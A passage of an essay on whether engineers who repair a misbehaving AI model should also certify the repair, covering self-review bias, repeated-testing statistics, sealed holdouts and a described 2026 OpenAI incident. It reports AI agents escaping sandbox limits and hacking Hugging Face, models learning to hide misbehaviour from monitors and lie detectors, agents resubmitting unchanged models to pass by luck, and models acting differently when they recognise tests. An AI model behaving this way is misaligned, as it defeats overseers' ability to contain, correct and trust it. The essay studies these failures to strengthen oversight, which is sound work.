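*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studies a bank whose loan officers earned more for lending more. For mortgage applications that looked risky on paper, a risk manager on a fixed salary also had to approve the loan. The bank used a sharp cut-off to decide which applications needed the second approval, and in May 2009 it extended the requirement to more of them.

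Berg analysed about 76,000 applications from 2008 to 2011, comparing loans on either side of the cut-off and loans made before and after the change. Review by a risk manager reduced defaults within two years by more than half. Near the cut-off, reviewed loans that had looked slightly riskier turned out safer than unreviewed loans that had looked better.

The risk managers never spoke to the borrowers and saw only the documents that loan officers sent them. The benefit also didn't depend on how experienced the loan officer was, which counts against the idea that risk managers were just more skilled. In slides for a talk on the study, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for naming saints, who has different incentives from the other side but no more knowledge. The comparison suggests that much of the effect comes from deterrence, since a loan officer who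 expects an awkward question about the cost of repairing an old house may not send in the application.

This is encouraging for certifiers who know less than the fixer, but the study compared one judge with two, so some of the improvement might have come from any second look, even by another loan officer on commission. The loan officers also had no past work of their own to defend, because they were judging applicants.

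Some officers apparently tried to avoid the review by changing the figures in an application after first entering them. Berg could see these changes, and allowing for them reduced the estimated benefit from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. If an AI company requires a certifier only for serious repairs, the training team will similarly be tempted to describe its repair as a minor adjustment, so somebody else should decide how serious it is.

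### Programmers testing their own code

Software engineers have long advised against testing one's own program. Glenford Myers gave two reasons in the textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). It is hard to switch from building something to trying to break it, and a programmer who has misread the specification will probably write tests that contain the same misreading. The second reason describes a blind spot that carries over from programming to testing, but Myers based it on reasoning and experience, not on an experiment.

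*Cleanroom Software Development: An Empirical Evaluation* (Richard Selby, Victor Basili and Terry Baker, 1987) reports an experiment in which fifteen teams of three each wrote the same program. Ten teams used Cleanroom, a method in which developers check their code by reading and reasoning about it, and only an independent tester runs it. The other five worked in a more traditional way. The Cleanroom teams' programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher proportion of tests based on expected use.

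The experiment is fairly weak support for separate certifiers. It had only fifteen small teams, and the method changed how people wrote the code as well as who tested it. Developers who know they will never run their program may write it more carefully. The experiment also measured the quality of the finished software, not whether the programmers would have passed a faulty version.

The record of the Shuttle's outside checkers also doesn't show whether any benefit came from their independence or from the extra checking, so the evidence about blind spots is weaker than the evidence about pay or exposure. This is a problem because a blind spot is probably the most likely reason for an honest engineer to pass a bad repair.

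### What each study varied

Changing who judges a repair, changing who pays the judge, and adding a later check are different remedies. The studies differ in which combination of them they test.

| Study | Who judges | Who pays, or how | Who will check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw's investment game | Varied: the person who made the first choice, or a newcomer | Same | Same |
| Valuations by auditors and agents | Varied: which side the judge works for | Form of pay varied in one experiment | Same |
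| Gujarat pollution audits | Varied: an auditor the plant chose, or one assigned at random | Varied | Varied |
| Mortgage approvals | Varied: a loan officer alone, or with a risk manager | The added judge had a fixed salary | Same |
| Ratings by loan officers | Same | Same | Varied |
| Cleanroom programming | Varied: an independent tester ran the code | Same | Same |

Staw's game comes closest to isolating the effect of responsibility for a past choice, but it has the poorest replication record. The largest effects come from real workplaces where somebody changed the checker's incentives or the chance of exposure. So the evidence is stronger for giving the certifier nothing to gain from approval, and for rechecking the verdict later, than for merely requiring that the certifier be a different person. A company that did only the last of these could easily pay for a separate certifier and still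 reproduce the problems of the old Gujarat system.

### Objections

Fixers have more to lose than any outsider if a repair fails. If the coding model tampers again in June, everyone will remember who repaired it in April. This should make fixers more careful, but it may also lead them to hide problems. The loan officers hid bad news because they had reputations to protect. Admitting a problem hurt them at once, while a problem they kept quiet about might go away or never come to light.

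The career records give a rough idea of when hiding pays. Bad news that a successor exposed did two to four times as much damage to an officer's career as bad news the officer reported. If admitting a fault costs $c$, exposure costs $kc$, and the chance of exposure is $q$, a purely self-interested person will hide the fault when

$$q \cdot kc < c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \frac{1}{k}.$$

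If $k$ is between 2 and 4, a self-interested engineer gains by hiding a fault whenever the chance of exposure is below a threshold of 25 to 50 per cent, depending on $k$. Engineers aren't purely self-interested, and nobody has measured $k$ for them. Still, AI companies often replace a model within months, which leaves little time for a hidden fault to come out. Concern for reputation doesn't prevent unconscious bias towards one's own repair, because a person who sincerely believes the repair works sees no risk in saying so.

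Professional norms protect against bias more than critics sometimes allow, but they don't remove it. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors rejected the company's accounting 71 per cent of the time even when they imagined working for it. They still showed the bias, although their profession had a detailed ethics code and a recent disaster to learn from. In Gujarat, auditors invented readings even though they could lose their certification, and AI engineers have no comparable licence to lose.

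A company might try to strengthen those norms by making fixers explain how they reached their verdict. Psychologists have found something similar, that people are less likely to persist with a failing course of action if they must answer for their reasoning and not just the outcome. However, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate that finding with materials very close to the original's. Written reasons still help whoever reviews the verdict, but it is doubtful that they can replace the review.

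A separate team might also be biased, because people whose job is to find faults may feel that they have to find some. Berg's rough figures for mortgages suggest that at least 85 per cent of the borrowers whom risk managers turned away would not have defaulted within two years. The bank was probably right to refuse them as a group, because it made so little profit on each loan, but an AI company would waste a lot of work if that share of the repairs it rejected were good.

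The bank limited this by expecting risk managers to accept a certain share of applications, and they approved about 80 per cent. An approval target can restrain an overcautious manager over thousands of mortgages, but an AI company should not copy it. At a company that makes six serious repairs a year, a similar target would require the certifier to pass roughly five of them, however bad they were. The company would do better to have somebody review a sample of rejections as well as approvals.

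The opposite worry is that a separate team will try to please the executive who is waiting for the model. The agents leaned towards their clients even on a fixed fee, which suggests that a salary alone won't prevent this. There is some evidence that a team inside the same company can still do better than the people who deal with the customer. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit-rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that handled the business of rating them. The study covers only one agency, and the surveillance team may have had other advantages.

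Separation can also change how fixers present their work. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment on managers who request project funding. When one superior approved the initial funding and another decided whether to continue it, subordinates had less reason to build a reputation for accurate forecasts, and they understated costs more at the start. This could cancel out the benefit of a fresh judge. A training team that faces a new certifier for every repair might oversell each one. The company should therefore give each certifier a record of how the team's earlier claims turned out.

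### AI engineers

Much of this should carry over to people who repair AI models. Their evidence is often ambiguous, they have usually promised a completion date, and admitting failure has immediate consequences for them. If anything, the doubtful cases in a model's logs leave more room for favourable judgements than a mortgage application does. The results that depend on clear outcomes transfer less well. A bank learns within two years whether a borrower has defaulted, and an engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again, but a tampering model may do its damage without anyone noticing.

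The size of the bias among AI engineers is a guess. None of these studies compared how often engineers pass their own bad repairs with how often they pass a colleague's, or showed whether lying, favouring their own work or blind spots would account for most of the difference. They also didn't weigh the benefit of a newcomer's impartiality against the disadvantage of not having made the repair.

A developer could measure this directly by mixing repaired models that it knows still misbehave with sound ones. The engineers who made each repair and equally skilled colleagues would judge the models from the same logs, and the developer would count how often each group passed a fix that had not worked. Using the same logs would isolate any tendency to favour one's own fix. In a second round, each person could design their own tests, so the results would also reflect blind spots in what people think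 to test. Giving some colleagues the fixer's notes would show how much of the fixer's knowledge can be handed over.

The main obstacle is collecting enough verdicts. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the developer would need about 290 verdicts on faulty repairs from each group. No company has that many serious incidents to draw on, but AI agents could inexpensively produce many imperfect repairs to small open models. Finding engineers to make the repairs would be harder, because the results would apply to engineers only if people did at least part of the fixing themselves.

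## How repeated testing lets a bad fix pass

Even an honest engineer with no attachment to a repair can certify a bad one by testing often enough. Suppose the coding company's first round of retraining has halved the rate of tampering, from 2 per cent of sessions to 1 per cent, and nothing the training team tries afterwards lowers it further. The company will return the model to service once it completes 300 fresh test tasks without tampering. The team makes a change, runs the test, sees the model fail and tries another change.

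### Passing by luck

If the model has a 1 per cent chance of tampering in each task, independently of the others, it will pass by luck with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 per cent. That is a respectable standard for a single attempt. But the team takes the test again after every change and stops at the first pass. If $k$ successive fixes change nothing, the chance that at least one of them passes is

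$$1-(1-0.049)^k,$$

which is about 40 per cent after ten fixes and 63 per cent after twenty. The team can then truthfully report that the model completed 300 new tasks without tampering. The report is misleading only if it omits the earlier failures. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the same trap with a cartoon about jelly beans: anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one that looks statistically significant.

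The failures matter because they affect how likely it is that a passing fix works. If half of a team's fixes eliminate tampering and the other half leave it at 1 per cent, about 5 per cent of the fixes that pass will be bad. If only one fix in twenty works, nearly half of those that pass will be bad. A certifier who sees only the passing result can't tell which kind of team produced it, but nineteen earlier failures would suggest the second kind.

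Luck alone is easy to deal with. Testing each attempt on 600 fresh tasks lowers the chance that any of twenty useless fixes passes to below 5 per cent. But it also makes more good fixes fail. A fix that cut tampering to one session in a thousand, which the company might happily accept, would pass 300 tasks 74 per cent of the time but 600 tasks only 55 per cent of the time.

### What a clean run establishes

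Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for what zero failures in $n$ trials establishes. If the true failure rate is $p$, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is why 300 clean tasks can't rule out a rate of nearly 1 per cent. To get the limit down to one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean tasks, and at 50,000 sessions a week that would still allow five cases of tampering. The rule applies to one test that the company planned in advance. It doesn't apply to the best of twenty.

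It also assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks a model most test questions in six wordings but counts each question once in the statistics, because the model's answers to the six wordings tend to agree. If the company's 300 tasks were 50 situations in six wordings each, and the wording did not affect the model's behaviour, the upper limit would be 6 per cent.

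The rule also doesn't account for tampering that the detector misses. If the company's detector misses one case in five, a model that tampers in 1 per cent of tasks passes 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten useless fixes passes rises from 40 to 61 per cent.

The tests must also run the model the way customers will. Kaplan retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a certifier who tested only the default setting could pass a model that misbehaves in ordinary use.

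A finding of "no significant change" should be read as carefully as a finding of no failures. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents that devise alignment fixes, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. All the winning fixes lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the test used 200 prompts, so every drop was within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that their check could rule out a collapse in ability but not certify that ability was unchanged.

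### When the fix fits the test

A bad fix can pass by luck even when every attempt uses new tasks, but reusing the same tasks is a worse problem. Suppose the team tests every fix on the same 300 tasks. A model that tampers 1 per cent of the time will fail about three of them. The engineers read those three sessions, notice that the model changed a configuration file each time, add similar cases to the training data and run the test again. The model now passes all 300 tasks, though its behaviour in real work may have barely changed. This is harder to prevent than dishonesty, because a conscientious engineer should read the failures.

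A separate certifier who reruns the same 300 tasks will probably get the same clean result, because they are relying on the same information as the engineers who made the fix. Even a certifier with no stake in the repair, a protected budget and years of experience will then pass the model in good faith.

Certifying a fix requires a held-out test, one the fixer has neither seen nor used while making the fix. Machine learning researchers routinely set aside part of their data for this purpose and call it the holdout. But even a holdout becomes less reliable if they keep consulting it.

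In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 records to learn from and another 10,000 held out for testing. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50 per cent accuracy. The analyst picked the 500 attributes most strongly correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation the holdout confirmed, and combined them into a predictor. It appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on the holdout but did no better than chance on fresh data. Although the analyst never trained on the holdout directly, using it to choose attributes fitted the predictor to its accidental patterns.

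### Rationing what the fixer learns

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout of 2015, limits how much the analyst can learn from each use. The analyst may ask for the average of any quantity $\phi$ that gives each record a value between 0 and 1. For the coding company, $\phi$ could be 1 if the model tampered in a task and 0 if it did not. An algorithm called Thresholdout calculates the average on the training data, $E_t[\phi]$, and on the holdout, $E_h[\phi]$, and checks whether

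$$|E_h[\phi]-E_t[\phi]| > T+\eta,$$

where $T$ is a fixed tolerance and $\eta$ is random noise. If the gap is smaller than that, the algorithm returns $E_t[\phi]$, which the analyst could already calculate. If the gap is larger, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added. It also deducts one from a budget $B$, and stops answering when the budget runs out.

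The noise comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that changing any one record hardly affects the probability of any result. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual records can't tailor a conclusion to them. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. If each question required fresh data, the amount of data needed would grow in proportion to the number of questions.

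The coding company should adopt the principle behind Thresholdout but not the algorithm itself. Dwork and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.04 in their simulation, and at that setting Thresholdout would usually treat a tampering rate of 1 per cent as no different from zero. A much smaller tolerance would require far more than 300 tasks.

A cruder calculation works for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the certifier keeps the 300 tasks sealed, answers "fail" without details, and the team stops at the first pass. When the team builds its tenth fix, all it knows about the sealed tasks is that the nine earlier fixes failed on them. The chance that any of ten useless fixes passes is then at most ten times the 4.9 per cent chance for a single fix, or 49 per cent, even though the certifier reuses the same tasks. With 600 sealed tasks, it is at most 2.4 per cent. But if the certifier hands over transcripts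 of the failures, the team can train the model to avoid those failures one by one, and no calculation of this kind applies.

### What happened when AI agents made the fixes

Chen and colleagues kept information from their AI agents in much this way. They told the agents which benchmarks to improve on and what each one measured, but never showed them the test questions. A separate evaluator ran the tests and returned only overall scores. The researchers told the agents nothing about the contents of a further benchmark, and file permissions kept the agents from reading it. Each agent also had to write up its method before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.

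The researchers also tested whether the fixes' gains extended beyond the hidden benchmark. They tried fixes on models up to 4.7 times larger and used Petri, an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and explores them over several turns of conversation. The gains mostly held. This is good evidence that a fixer can make real progress without seeing the certifier's questions.

The agents usually had three to five benchmarks to improve at once, and this mattered. When a team worked on only one benchmark, for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads), its best fix closed 70.9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On two benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, the same fix closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap, making the model worse on the second. On a third unseen benchmark, it closed 69.4 per cent. A certifier who had reserved only that third benchmark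 would have passed the fix, so a sealed test still has to cover enough of the ways a model can misbehave.

The researchers also partly compromised their hidden benchmark by using it to choose among the leading fixes for each failure. They ran Petri on the fix that did best, so, as they point out, only Petri remained an untouched test. For deception, that fix scored 5.7 out of 10 on Petri, where higher is worse, compared with 7.5 for the original model and 5.4 for a fix from the middle of the rankings. The top-ranked fix therefore showed no benefit over the middle-ranked one on Petri. The comparison covers only four fixes for each of two failures, so it can't establish that gains from higher-ranked fixes always level off.

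Some of the agents tried to pass by luck. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one such rerun reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and it used a method that already worked well. Still, an agent that needs half an hour for each attempt can make many attempts in a week. The researchers could spot the reruns only because they had a record of every attempt.

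### Training a model against its detector

Engineers fixing a model can also make a detector less reliable by training the model on the detector's verdicts. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Kaplan summarises, a second model monitored the first model's written reasoning, and the researchers penalised the first model whenever the monitor caught it misbehaving. The first model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

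This doesn't always happen. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small models using a detector that looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. They scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, a lie scores $2-3d$ on average, which is more than the truth scores only when $d$ is below a third. But a model that experiments with its own answers may find the lies that the detector tends to miss.

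In some runs, the trained models lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. In others, they became honest, which was more likely when the detector was accurate and when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, with less room to experiment, lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic levels of detection. The researchers had to use a different judge to count the lies, because the detector passes both models that tell the truth and models that evade it.

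The same limit applies to newer detectors. The one in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) works only on models that nobody has trained to evade it. If the coding company's fixer uses the tampering detector as part of the reward, the certifier should use a different detector that the fixer did not use in training.

Training can also fix only the kind of behaviour that the tests examine. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more widely misaligned. Further safety training on chat conversations made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A certifier who tested the coding model only in conversation would miss the behaviour during unattended work that got it withdrawn.

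### Catching, retraining and testing again

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, proposes a strategy of repeated testing for early human-level AI. The developer audits a model during training with several different methods, called "bumpers". If any of them reveals signs of misalignment, engineers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

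The essay acknowledges that every round puts some selection pressure on the tests, so the model that finally passes after many rounds may be one that evades them. Its author thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three tests might run into trouble after a few rounds.

That difference is plausible if the tests miss different things. Six independent tests that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous models would together miss one in a million, so the risk over a thousand rounds would be only about 0.1 per cent. With two such tests, the risk over ten rounds would be nearly 10 per cent. But if one dangerous model in a hundred is of a kind that all six tests miss, ten rounds with six tests would be about as risky as ten rounds with two. No one knows how often that happens,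 and the programmers who separately made the same mistakes with radar data are a reason not to assume it is rare. These figures also leave out what the engineers learn, which makes later models more likely to pass, for both good and bad reasons.

### Models that recognise a test

Sealing a test keeps the fixer from knowing the questions, but the model may still be able to tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning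 to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models, which had shown almost no awareness of being tested, nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

Recognising a test doesn't have to change how a model behaves. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The newest models give more cause for concern. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and found internal signs in 43 per cent of them that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 per cent. As cheema reasonably complains, Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

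In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

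If the repaired coding model reacted as strongly, a tampering rate of 1 per cent in real sessions would fall to about 0.2 per cent in tests, and the model would pass all 300 tasks at the first attempt more than half the time. A certifier from another department or company would get the same result unless their tasks looked more like real work. The certifier could build tasks from customers' projects, with permission, and check whether models can tell them apart from ordinary sessions. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues took the related precaution of rejecting any fix that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. That check can miss awareness that a model never expresses, a problem Anthropic has acknowledged with its own recent models.

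### Fixers need feedback

Engineers can object that a bare "fail" gives them almost nothing to work with, since they won't know whether the model tampered with a test or refused to correct a faulty one. It would also be perverse for a certifier to discover a new danger and not tell the people who could fix it. Good tests are scarce too. If the company's logs contain forty confirmed cases of tampering, the engineers can't learn from any that the company reserves for certification.

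One partial solution is to give the team fixing the model plenty of practice tasks, with full transcripts, and keep secret only the tests that decide the verdict. When the model fails, the certifier can also tell the team a little about the failure, for example that the model still tampers when a deadline is close. This gives the team something to investigate without revealing the tasks. But each hint makes the test somewhat less useful, because the team may then fix the behaviour only near deadlines.

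The certifier could instead reveal everything and write new tests for the next attempt. This gives the fixer the most help and the certifier the cleanest evidence, but the work adds up with each attempt. AI models can write tests with little effort, though they may keep producing tests based on the same idea of what tampering looks like. Rewording old tests isn't enough either. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, and the model often recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

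A cap on attempts limits the damage from any information about the tests that leaks out. With three attempts at 600 fresh tasks, useless fixes have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a pass. After the third failure, the company could require a new diagnosis or give the repair to a different team. But a cap might encourage engineers to run the certifier's tests unofficially before submitting a fix, so the cap works only if they have no other access to those tests.

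A log of every attempt makes the other measures enforceable and takes almost no effort to keep, though it prevents none of this by itself. It should include failed and abandoned runs and any hints the certifier gave. Software can write the entries automatically, so the log needn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A certifier who finds nineteen failures before a pass can ask for a larger, fresh test before accepting the result.

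For this problem, a fixer who judges the results of a test whose tasks have been kept secret may be safer than a separate certifier who reruns tasks that everyone knows. The fixer could compare the totals with a pass mark that the company had set in advance. Somebody else would still have to write the tasks, keep them secret and decide when to replace them, because a fixer who did those jobs would know the questions.

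## What a separate certifier may not know

The strongest objection to separating fixing from certifying is that the certifier may not learn what the fixer knows. The engineers who retrained the coding model have read the training data, watched earlier attempts fail and formed a view of the cause. They will have written some of this down, but they would mention much of the rest only if asked, because it seems to them obvious or too minor to record.

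Suppose the team's tool for locking test files kept crashing on projects in one old programming language, so the engineers left those projects out of the retraining. Customers use the language in 2 per cent of sessions, and the repaired model still tampers in one in five of those, or 0.4 per cent of all sessions. A certifier who draws 300 tasks at random from ordinary work has a 30 per cent chance of seeing no tampering. A certifier who has heard about the crashes can write 30 tasks in the old language, and the model would complete all 30 without tampering only about once in 800 attempts. Random sampling would require nearly 1,700 tasks to give the same assurance.

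One remark from the fixer can therefore replace a great deal of testing. Auditors who have also consulted for a client are supposed to benefit in a similar way from what they learned as consultants, an effect called knowledge spillover. But this is a reason to let the fixer certify only if a separate certifier couldn't get the same information another way.

### What fits in a document

Engineers can give a separate certifier a list of the training data, the code for the new reward, the exact weights and a log of attempts. They could also include a note about the crashing tool, if the company's form had a question about what they had left out. But people write down what they expect a reader to need, and engineers who have spent three weeks on a problem are poor judges of what a newcomer doesn't know.

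Some of what the team knows is of little use to a certifier as a written description. Training data may run to millions of examples, and a summary contains only the patterns its author noticed. The certifier needs access to the company's own systems to search the data, run the old and new models side by side, and test copies of the model saved partway through retraining.

Other things come out only in conversation, such as which explanation the team favoured before a deadline forced a decision, which logs they have learnt to distrust, and why one engineer opposed the fix. People may be unwilling to put a colleague's doubts in writing. They may also not realise that a detail matters until somebody asks a follow-up question, which a certifier who only reads the files can't do.

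### Finding a hidden objective without having trained it

Anthropic researchers tested how well people can investigate a model that somebody else trained in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One team gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it without knowing how the model had been trained. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, even by exploiting their flaws. The first team trained the model partly on invented documents about those flaws, and also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

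Three of the four teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tested the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

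None of the successful teams had trained the model, so people didn't need to have trained it to find out what was wrong with it. The game is weaker evidence that these teams succeeded because of their access, since only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also couldn't compare outsiders with the people who trained the model, because they already knew the answer. It suited people who could read the training data, since the first team's documents described the flaws that the model had learnt to exploit. The coding model's data would contain no document explaining why it tampers. Players in an auditing game also have good reason to expect that there is something to find, whereas a certifier has to decide when to stop looking.

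*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of audits, with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting a foreign power's interests. Some versions learnt the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

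With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool, which raised this to 58 per cent, used a second model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Haiku 4.5 is a small and fairly old model, so the tools might rank differently with a stronger investigator. The agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for a clue, or had the right evidence and failed to form a hypothesis from it, so a certifier evidently needs skill as well as access. None of the tools let the agent see the training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's game all had.

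How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits when the model had learnt from documents. Its advantage largely disappeared when the model had learnt from example conversations and then gone through the more effective training against confessing. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour got into a model therefore can't tell which tool to rely on, or how much to conclude from a search that finds nothing. The engineers who fix the model often have a good idea of how the behaviour got in, and can tell the auditor in a sentence.

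Both experiments suggest that a newcomer can make up for much of what the author knows if the company opens its systems and the newcomer can use them. Neither experiment involved judging whether a repair had worked.

### OpenAI's repair of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and unable to communicate with one another. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had repaired that server only days before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

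| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board on the server, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of the server makes it unavailable |
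| 5 July | Responders find signs of a serious compromise and open a security incident. They take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI removes a shared credential, blocks the vulnerable routes, limits what agents can ask of the server and brings a rebuilt version online |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again just after midnight, and by the afternoon have a new message board |
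| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A fresh alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to its connection with Hugging Face |

The repair failed quickly. In the records that outside investigators later examined, the earliest restarted run began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents got back online roughly three hours later. OpenAI then took eleven days to notice.

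Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI executives in early August, described the repair as a partly unsuccessful attempt to stop the agents' messages. But according to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild was meant to repair a security hole and cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

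The repair seems to have closed that hole. Agents who tried to regain administrator rights on 9 July failed, and others who succeeded on 13 July used a different flaw. In software engineering terms, the repair might have passed verification, because it blocked the route the responders meant to block, but it would have failed validation, because the agents were still not safely contained.

OpenAI had fixed the agents' environment but not the models. Some of the agents that built the second message board came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded models for probing their environment and getting round restrictions. Closing one route would not remove a learnt habit of looking for others. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz harshly criticises the company for patching and rebuilding the server while letting the models go on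 training. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but this was very little evidence that the server was secure, given how many agents would soon be trying.

### Would a separate certifier have caught it?

Neither OpenAI nor METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, names the person or team that approved the restart. METR writes only that "OpenAI gave approval", so we cannot tell whether the people who repaired the server also cleared it, or what evidence they considered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair in the case of the restart, since whoever approved it presumably had reasons.

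One explanation for the failure is that nobody independent judged the repair. OpenAI mentions no outside reviewer, and evaluations resumed two days after the company opened the incident. But a separate person may have approved the restart without appearing in the published account. The other explanation is that whoever judged the repair lacked information that colleagues already had. OpenAI says the leaders of the response were in that position.

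If the security team had spoken to the team that saw the message board in May, that looks more likely to have prevented the break-in than bringing in an independent certifier. A certifier who arrived on 6 July would have received the security team's file, describing a compromised server, a leaked credential and some vulnerable routes. The certifier would have confirmed that the credential was gone and the routes were closed, and would probably have approved the restart. If the security team had instead judged its own repair, but had first spoken to the other team, it would have learnt that agents had been finding ways around their restrictions for weeks, in training as well as in tests. A sensible response would have been to keep the evaluations off, or at least to watch the new server for messages.

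The June alert complicates this explanation. The responders who handled it found the message board, but on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. The information reached people who could have acted on it, and they underestimated its importance. Someone with no stake in finishing the evaluations might have judged it differently, although OpenAI has not said that any such stake influenced the advice.

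There is also reason for caution about this explanation because it comes from OpenAI's review of its own conduct. A company may be more comfortable saying that information failed to reach the right people than that someone approved a restart too hastily. OpenAI's agreement with METR put the company's investigation and planned remedies outside METR's remit.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, however, it both supports and weakens the objection to separate certifiers. The certifier needed knowledge that was hard to get from the incident file. But that knowledge belonged to another team, not to the people who made the repair, so letting them certify their own work would not have supplied it. Engineers who fix a model usually know the most about their own changes, but they may know no more than anyone else about what the model has been doing elsewhere in the company.

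OpenAI now plans to decide in advance who has authority over several steps in a misalignment incident, including pausing activity, isolating systems and "approving restoration". It also intends to specify which behaviours must trigger a response and which teams must take part. Involving more teams should make it more likely that someone remembers an earlier sighting of the behaviour, and naming the approver would make it clear who has to ask about one. But the published plan does not require the approver to be someone other than the people who made the repair, so OpenAI could carry it out in full and still let them approve their own work.

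### Independence with an employee's access

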